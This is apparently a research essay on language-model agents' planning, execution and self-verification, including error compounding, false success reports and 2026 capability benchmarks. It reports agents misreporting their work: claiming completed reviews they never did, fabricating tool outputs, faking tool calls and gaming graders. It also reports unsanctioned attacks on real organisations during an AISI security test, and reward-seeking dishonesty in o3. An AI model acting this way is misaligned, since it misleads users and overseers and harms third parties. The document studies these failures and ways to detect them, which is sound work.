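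In open-ended tasks, naming the next subgoal helped JEV more than supplying relevant facts. JEV chose correctly in 71.6% of 644 household situations. A list of the facts a planner would need raised its accuracy by 5.3 points, while naming the next subgoal, such as fetching the cup, raised it by 16.3. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 95.3% of the time without help, and no extra information raised its accuracy by more than 2.5 points.

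### Judgement and conduct in a security test

None of these tasks gave a model any reason to prefer the wrong action. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raises a question about values. In July 2026 its staff ran a cybersecurity test with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that some agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was among the models involved.

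In October, AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack. At first, the institute had not known when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed the test was fictional. If an agent mistakenly thinks it is in a simulation, correcting that belief ought to change what it does. But a model could also attack a target it knew to be real, even if it would have called the attack harmful when asked.

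Such a mismatch could resemble the difference Perrier and Bennett draw between having access to a fact and having it at hand when acting. The model would judge the harm if asked about it directly, but might never consider it during a long technical task. Or it might consider the harm but give more weight to finishing the task. The belief-action gap would not detect this second possibility, because it relies on values inferred from an agent's conduct, and an agent that always put the task first would seem to have acted on its values perfectly.

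A mistaken belief is a natural explanation for some separate incidents Anthropic has investigated. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

If a model gives more weight to its task than to the harm, its conduct is not a mistake, and better reasoning would not necessarily improve it, because the model could use the extra ability to finish the task.

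### Carrying out a plan someone else has made

A model that nearly always chooses correctly can still fail a long task, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so that only execution was tested. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common five-letter words. The plan was the sequence of words to look up, given one per turn, and the models had to keep a running total. If "apple" is 14, "chair" is −30 and "river" is 52, and the words arrive in that order, the correct answers are 14, −16 and 36.

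All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. When they had to answer without reasoning in writing, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the task never became harder and required no extra knowledge.

If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, it completes H steps with probability p<sup>H</sup>. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task it can complete at that rate:

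H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues point out that this arithmetic is also a reason for optimism about long tasks. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable task ten times longer. This could explain how gains on short tests can seem to be slowing down while the software tasks in METR's measurements keep getting longer. However, an airline is unlikely to accept an agent that fails half its customers. If the agent must complete 99% of its tasks, the last column shows that the same improvement only extends the manageable task from one step to ten.

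### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula's assumptions did not hold for these models. A model with constant accuracy would fall below 50% at turn 15 if it got about 95.5% of steps right. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn but still fell below 50% by turn 15, because its accuracy per turn fell during the task.

This could happen because models do worse as the text gets longer, or because their own earlier mistakes affect them. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by editing the record of the model's previous answers, varying the share that were wrong from none to all, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. When every previous answer was correct, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost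 overcame the effect of length, but wrong answers in the record still lowered their accuracy.

A plausible reason is that a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. The imitation bound discussed earlier describes a different cause, in which a mistake leads to more mistakes by taking the agent into situations that its training did not cover. Keeping a running total involves no unfamiliar situations, and only the record gets worse.

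The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models toward correct results rather than just likely continuations. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

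Deleting old turns from the record helped the models that don't reason first. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything that matters from earlier turns. An airline agent that discarded old messages would lose the customer's condition about a full refund. Telling models to recheck their previous answers was less successful, because the rechecking used up context and introduced new errors.

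There are signs of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in a simulated web shop and 20% in GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, looked like self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the running total, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying it from the record or may have the same wrong idea as before.

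Models also differ greatly in how much they can do in a single turn. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave the models all the words at once, let them reason first, and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below applies their formula in reverse.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
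| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

A test of single steps could hardly distinguish these models, yet one of them completed a list 18 times as long as another. Reasoning before answering made an even larger difference. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100. The models in the table date from 2025 and have had several successors, so the numbers are weak evidence of the current limit.

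A language model with a code interpreter doesn't have to add up 2,000 numbers itself, because it can write a short program that makes no mistakes however long the list is. Sinha and colleagues reply that many steps of real work are too vague to hand over to a program, and that the model must still reliably call the right tools in the right order.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The distinction between planning and execution bears on a dispute from the summer of 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt contained the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues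 took this as evidence that the models' reasoning was less general than it looked.

Sinha and colleagues reply that the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and that they failed in carrying it out. The arithmetic shows how far this can go. A tower of n disks takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task and squares the chance of completing it. For a model that gets 99.9% of moves right and never corrects itself:

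| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model's ability to make a move is the same in every row, even though its accuracy appears to collapse. A steep fall in accuracy therefore can't show that a model has reached the limit of what it can reason about. This explanation also fits the result with the algorithm in the prompt, because giving a model a plan doesn't help if it already has one.

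Execution errors don't explain everything Shojaee and colleagues found. One of their models reliably solved a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11, so length can't explain the failure. Because the Tower of Hanoi is a famous exercise with a known solution method, following that method for many moves is weaker evidence of planning than Sinha and colleagues suggest. Alex Lawsen separately objected that some of Shojaee and colleagues' larger puzzles required more text than the models could produce and that some of the river crossings had no solution.

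The broader claim that reasoning models break down on long problems has not held up. Corrêa and colleagues reported that GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, which is longer than the solution for ten disks, and GPT-5 had to find that plan as well as write it out. One lesson of the dispute is that failure on a long task is evidence about reasoning only if the model also fails on short tasks of the same kind, or makes its mistakes where it has to make a decision.

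### Missing faculty or unreliability

More reasoning helped models in nearly every experiment here. It narrowed the belief-action gap, ended self-conditioning, and left GPT-6.1 with few errors of the kind JEV made. If models lacked some faculty for turning conclusions into actions, more reasoning should not have helped much, since it would only have produced more conclusions. Gemma 2 27B is a partial exception, because it reasoned in writing and still ignored its own scores in the button game. But it was a small model that had not been trained to reason at length, and its reasoning contained the mistake.

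The failures also do not look like random slips. If they were, asking a model several times and taking the most common answer should correct them. Sinha and colleagues tried this with as many tokens as the model would have used for reasoning, and it helped only slightly. Li and colleagues found 141 situations in which all 14 competent fast systems read the facts correctly but acted wrongly, though none would be expected by chance. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of them.

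The errors seem to come from tendencies that many models share. The models stay with an option that has already rewarded them, continue a pattern from the record, or act on a fact that stands out. Training on likely continuations might be expected to produce such habits, and further training can weaken them. Besides using reinforcement learning, Schmied and colleagues trained their 2B model to imitate the UCB rule, after which it did about as well as the rule. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train small models to search scientific papers and reward them separately for drafting a plan and for following it. They want to stop an agent from repeating the same search after it has realised that the answer is in another section. The trained agents needed fewer steps with no loss of accuracy, though that doesn't show directly that they follow their own conclusions more often.

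So the evidence mostly suggests that models act unreliably rather than lack a faculty, although neither would explain a model that knowingly put its task ahead of avoiding the harm. Unreliability can still matter a great deal when actions are hard to undo. Suppose an airline agent took 20 steps per request and made one error in 10,000 steps, roughly the rate that GPT-5's score implies for simple addition. It would make a mistake on about one request in 500, so an airline with 50,000 requests a day would have to find about 100 mishandled requests each day.

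## Finding out whether an action worked

To find those mishandled requests, the airline or its agent has to learn what each action did. This often fails because the agent takes one stage of an action as proof of the next. The software can reject a command, or accept it and then do nothing or the wrong thing. Even a command that has its intended effect may not complete the customer's task.

| What has happened | In the refund case | Evidence that establishes it | What it leaves open |
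|---|---|---|---|
| The agent issued the command | It called the refund function | The harness's log of tool calls | Whether the payment system accepted the request |
| The system accepted the command | The function returned "ok" | The response to the call | Whether a refund went out |
| The command had its intended effect | The payment record shows a refund | A new query to the payment record | Whether this is what the customer asked for |
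| The task is complete | The flight is cancelled and the refund is for the full amount | The records, compared with the customer's request and the airline's rules | Whether the money reaches the customer, which takes five to seven business days |

A timeout shows only that the agent issued the command, so the agent in the earlier example could be at most 43% confident that the refund had gone through.

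Agents sometimes fail before the first row of the table. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which GPT-5, acting as a customer-service agent, committed to an action after the customer confirmed it but never issued the tool call. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a group of failures near the end of the task, in which agents successfully transferred a case to a human, treated the task as finished, and left out the required closing actions.

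### How often agents claim success falsely

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured false success in 9,876 recorded runs of τ²-Bench by agents from eight model families. The benchmark marks a run as failed if the final state doesn't match the reference, and 1,730 runs failed. Software then sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" as claims of success and phrases such as "I cannot" as honest admissions. Advani checked 200 of these labels by hand and found that 91.5% were right.

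| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs. Most runs succeeded, so false successes made up about one in ten of all airline and retail runs.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also operate the phone and see whether it works, so the customer is likely to correct an agent that wrongly says it has fixed the connection. This could explain why false success was so rare there, but Advani treats it only as a hypothesis. There were just 15 cases, and telecom was the only set of tasks with this feature, so some other difference between the tasks could be responsible.

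The rate also varied widely between models. False success accounted for 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, between 30% and 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen reasons at length before it acts, but in its false successes it typically explained why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

The labels probably mix rule violations with false reports. A run can fail because the agent did something the rules forbid, so an agent that cancelled an ineligible ticket and truthfully said so could be grouped with one that misinformed the customer by claiming a cancellation it never made.

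Advani found a higher rate in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps. There the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent recorded success in 1,425 (75.8%). The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which all predate 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. It also excludes two of the four agent designs in the data because they recorded success whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome.

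False claims were more common on the easiest AppWorld tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%). Typically, the agent read from the apps several times, changed nothing, and then declared the task complete.

### Why judges missed false success

Advani asked five language models to judge from the record of a run whether it had succeeded, using several different prompts. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification.

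The wording of the agent's messages seems to have misled the judges. Three of them rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for runs with confident claims than for runs with admissions of failure, whatever the actual outcome. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the best judge improved only from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message.

Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best score of 0.54, but this test is much less informative. The judges rated whether the task was complete, and the score measured how well their ratings separated false successes from honest failures. Since both groups had failed, a perfect judge would have rated them the same and scored about 0.5.

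Simple classifiers did better on τ²-Bench. They counted words and short phrases in the record and learned which ones were typical of false success. They scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. If an airline used one to select the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review, the airline would catch 72% of the false successes, but half of the selected runs would be false alarms.

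Advani contrasts this 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the two figures aren't comparable. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the classifier ranked and about 45% of those the judge ranked. A judge that selected a tenth of its runs could catch at most 22% of the false successes, even if every run it selected was one. The scores of 0.83 and 0.64 are a fairer comparison, and the classifier still does better.

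The classifier recognises a style of writing and doesn't check any bookings. Its score fell to 0.69 or lower when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed its verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases.

### What coding agents say about their own work

An airline agent that falsely claims success may never have looked at the booking. When an agent misreports its own actions, the error is harder to excuse, because its transcript records them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench to measure this kind of misreporting. They asked 12 models to review collections of 100 or more files, such as the code of a payment service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to describe how they had scoped the review. Every collection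 fitted within the context window of each proprietary model.

A file counted as read if one distinctive line from it appeared in a tool's output. Even by this lenient standard, 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%) left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the model claimed a complete review, in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap. The share of incomplete runs in which the model misled the user, by a false claim or by silence, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in 66%.

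Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely reported a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Runs that reported a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was partial.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required half of the runs to delegate reading to subagents, which are further copies of a model working on parts of the task. With delegation, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of them that misled the user rose from 81% to 94%. The rates may not apply to everyday work, since there were only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

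*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real sessions between developers and coding agents. Of 435 reports by agents on their own work, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or did not support. Some of these discrepancies were minor, such as a wrong count of unfinished tasks. The developers had chosen to log their sessions in public projects, so the sample may not represent company software.

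In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed change waiting for approval. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But the pull request drew on a branch in a contributor's copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a different branch in the main copy. The server accepted the push, but the pull request was not updated. The developer noticed because it still showed conflicts.

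### Failing to stop after success

An agent can also complete a task without realising it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. At each step, the agent received only a first-person camera image, with no signal of whether its action had worked. It had to end each task with a report, which the researchers compared with the true state of the house. They counted how often the agent reached the goal, and how often it reached the goal and reported it correctly.

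Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. Doubao also reported correctly in 37.1% of all tasks, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 tasks where InternVL reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps without submitting a report. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were movements around the house.

When models correctly reported success, they did so within about two steps of achieving it, so slow recognition alone doesn't explain the failures to report success. Continuing after success mostly wasted steps in the household tasks, but an airline agent that continued could issue a duplicate refund.

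Other models erred in the opposite direction. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of its tasks with a report that didn't match the state of the house, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0%. For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress.

### What causes false reports

An agent might wrongly claim success because it has misjudged the state, because it tends to end with a confident statement whatever the state, or because training rewarded it for appearing to finish. Any of these could explain the claims made at zero progress. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may have misread the scene or may report success just to end the task, and that their test doesn't show which.

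They partly separated the causes by telling the agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. This information helped agents carry out tasks but did not reveal whether they had reached the goal. If false reports came only from trouble with carrying out tasks, they should have declined along with that trouble. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, improved by 8 to 14 points at both reaching goals and reporting them. InternVL bumped into obstacles much less often but still ran out of steps without reporting. Claude Sonnet 4's false-report rate fell by 23 points, but its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points, and it more often failed to report.

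In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. The model gave a dishonest answer in 14.1% of cases. Most of these answers presented a value the tool had not supplied, and a few attributed the failure to a restriction that didn't exist.

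When the tool returned an error, the model never answered dishonestly. When the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out, it did so 45.3% of the time. The model was therefore not inclined to claim success whatever happened. It took the system's acceptance of its request as evidence that it had the answer. (The definition of dishonesty is fairly strict, because it includes repeating the blacked-out text as if it were the value.)

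Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Dishonest answers fell to 0.87%, although the tool returned the same unusable data as before. The model could evidently detect most of the failures. By default it answered without checking whether the call had worked, so much of what looks like misjudgement is habit. The experiment used a small model from 2025, and three other models showed the same failure.

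Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested the role of training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each and trained them further on invented documents, which taught one copy that its grader (the process that scores its work) rewarded completing tasks and the other that it rewarded honesty. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

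| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both copies had the same task, so misjudging the state can't explain the difference between them. The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 points during training. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on its beliefs about what earns reward. It doesn't show how often this happens in released models, which also go through safety training.

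Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI has attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. They also suggest a more innocent explanation, that the training tasks may have been easy enough that the model always did the work it reported. Nothing in training would then have distinguished doing the work from saying so, and the model would claim work it hadn't done only later, on longer and more tedious tasks. OverclaimBench can't show which explanation is right.

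Nobody has yet worked out how much each cause contributes to false success in tasks like the airline's. The separate factual questions Li and colleagues used could help. If an agent correctly answered that the refund had failed but told the customer it had gone through, misjudging the state would be an unlikely cause.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is for the harness to read the state back after each action, but it has to query the right thing. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check, but the check had tested an older version of the software. Passing tests have the same limitation. The 225 tests in the pull-request case were not designed to show where the code had gone.

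An independent checker can compare the agent's report with the records. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build one called FaithDetector, which splits a report into separate claims and looks for evidence of each, guided by a list of common errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers asked the same model to find unfaithful claims without this procedure, the figures were 60% and 79%. So a language model can be a useful judge if it has to check each claim against the records, although the same team designed both the checker and the standard for grading it.

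Such a checker needs records that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR after OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Users can't be relied on to catch failed actions either. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents about how delegated work goes wrong in *Babysitting AI Agents*. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. The survey recorded users' impressions and didn't test what they would detect, but the results fit the refund case, where a customer may wait a week for the money before suspecting anything.

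Even an accurate check of the final state can miss errors in how the agent got there. An agent might cancel the right flight without waiting for the customer to confirm, or give the right refund while misstating the rules. Cao and colleagues call this *corrupt success*. They used GPT-5 to look for violations in runs of the original τ-bench that ended in the correct state.

| Agent | Retail: task successes | Retail: successes without violations | Airline: task successes | Airline: successes without violations |
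|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation, depending on the model and the tasks. Mistral did better than Kimi on the retail tasks when judged by final state alone, but worse once violations counted. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. Forbidden actions made up only a quarter to a third of the violations in those cases. Most of the others were false statements about the rules, the bookings or what the agent had done. The measure treats every violation as equally serious, so it doesn't show how many of these runs would have harmed a customer.

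A checker needs the record of every step as well as the final state to detect corrupt success. Software can instead prevent some rule violations, for example by rejecting a cancellation until the customer has confirmed it.

Many goals also have no test that captures them. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives the example of a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. The report passes a check that the file exists and can pass a language model's general assessment of quality. A program could catch the error by recalculating the percentage, if someone had thought to write that check, but it is harder to test whether the report emphasises what its readers need to know.

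Developers can also train models to report truthfully. OpenAI gave models impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues note that the GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't show that the training had no effect, since nobody tested the same models without it. Admitting that a task is impossible also differs from admitting that one stopped reading partway through a long list of files.

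Rewards for truthfulness can go wrong as well. If a model loses reward only for false claims, it can avoid the penalty by saying very little. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing graders with three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one overcautious. The grader should give all three the same credit for the task, but only the accurate report should score well for truthfulness. They also warn that training against an imperfect detector could teach agents to evade it. The tests used in training may be faulty too. In *EnvOpt*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on GPT-6 Astra build training tasks for smaller models. They describe cases in which the automatic checks gave rewards that did not reflect whether the model had met the task's requirements.

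### Who has to do the checking

The customer needs either the model or the harness to check the payment record, but has no reason to care which. Sethi and colleagues' results suggest that an outside signal can be enough, since Gemini stopped answering dishonestly once the tool reported its own failures. Zhu and Cai would count such a check as assurance.

The result of the check still has to affect what the agent does next. A monitor that detects a missing refund the next morning protects the customer, but it doesn't help the agent recover while the customer is waiting. Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in the simulated houses also suggests that better information can stop an agent from making false claims without leading it to correct ones.

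Like the checks that Dignum and Dignum propose, outside checks work best when someone can specify the expected result in advance. That is hard when an agent chooses its own intermediate steps, because nobody can write a check for a step they didn't foresee. A general-purpose harness could have confirmed that the coding agent's push succeeded, but it would have had no information about which pull request the developer cared about. The agent had that information in its instructions and had the tools to check the pull request, but it did so only after the developer questioned its report. It then found the mistake, pushed the code to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request had updated.

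## What the strongest agents show

The coding agent that pushed to the wrong branch corrected its mistake only after a developer questioned it. A defender of language models can reply that stronger models need less and less of this help, because they already complete long tasks in fairly simple harnesses. This is the best argument that a model that reasons well about actions can also act well in an ordinary harness. Several results from 2026 support it, but they measure different things, and people did much more of the checking in some cases than in others.

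### Long tasks that agents complete

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 paid projects from 23 fields that freelancers had already completed. An agent receives the client's brief and files and works alone, and people judge whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

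A rise of that size in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the idea that language-model agents lack something essential to acting. But the index doesn't test whether an agent can tell its good work from its bad. A client who gave Fable 5.2 a hundred such projects could expect about 59 results worse than a freelancer's, and someone would have to identify them. In the original tests, 45.6% of failures involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. An agent that opened its files before submitting them could probably have caught many of the malformed ones.

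METR measures how long a task an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

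Here t is the time people take, h is the horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is ½.

The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 72 minutes, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take them less than three minutes.

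METR's plot showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that eightfold annual growth continued, the horizon a year after Opus 4.5 would be about 39 hours. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. This gap helps explain why *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

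The November update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, while judgement lagged behind coding. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) similarly judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. That assessment relied mainly on one optimisation task and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the text.

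Agents attempt METR's tasks without help, but it may not be safe to leave them alone for the length of their time horizon. Zhu and Cai point out that the tasks are comparatively clean, and that human completion time is a proxy for difficulty, not for how long an agent can run unattended.

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, is closer to ordinary work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Sumner describes converting about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Reading all of it in that time would mean getting through about 81 lines a minute for ten hours a day, so the engineer can't have checked every line closely. Software must have done most of the detailed checking.

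A port is unusually well suited to this because the old program shows what the new one should do, Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of mistake, and tests can compare the two versions. The project shows that an agent can carry out a very long job when its environment keeps reporting errors. It is weaker evidence of autonomy because an engineer was there to supply missing steps. It is also a single success, described by Bun's creator after Anthropic had bought the project.

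Companies report high scores on office work too. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the top score, 75.5%, on banking, law and consulting tasks that take professionals several hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### Epoch's own work

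Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its employees' work. In the October round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help. Staff graded the results against the standard they apply to one another's work.

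*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria. Work at this level still fails, because Epoch would reject or revise it if an employee submitted it. In the November round, which included newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

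In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have helped much.

A failure from October shows why reading the result of an action isn't always enough. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent observed the results accurately, but Hong and colleagues report that it treated the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A harness that reread the results would have returned the same numbers. To find the mistake, the agent had to consider whether its own action had caused the missing answers.

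Epoch's standard is strict. If a task had 20 criteria and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 about 2% of the time. Epoch also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one attempt, and the group now partly automates that work. The finding that models fail every task therefore leaves out at least one task that a model could usually do.

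| Evidence | What counts as success | Who or what checks it | Help during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A result at least as good as a freelancer's | People, afterwards | None |
| METR's time horizon | Completing a task that people have timed | Mostly software | None |
| Port of Bun | A working version in Rust | Compiler, tests and an engineer | One engineer supervises |
| Epoch's test | Work an employee could submit | Epoch's staff, by hand | None |

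These results are compatible, because an agent can do better than a particular freelancer on two projects in five and still produce nothing that a research group would publish without changes. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, reaches a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He thinks the model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and that its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

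*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that separates knowing a method from carrying it out. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were each given 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique. The benchmark was the technique in a recent human paper on the same problem, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gains after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

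Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the published method, while Fable 5.1 began to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short in a separate run where it was given the paper's text. This is one research problem, but it is good evidence that carrying out an idea can be hard for a model even when it doesn't have to come up with the idea itself.

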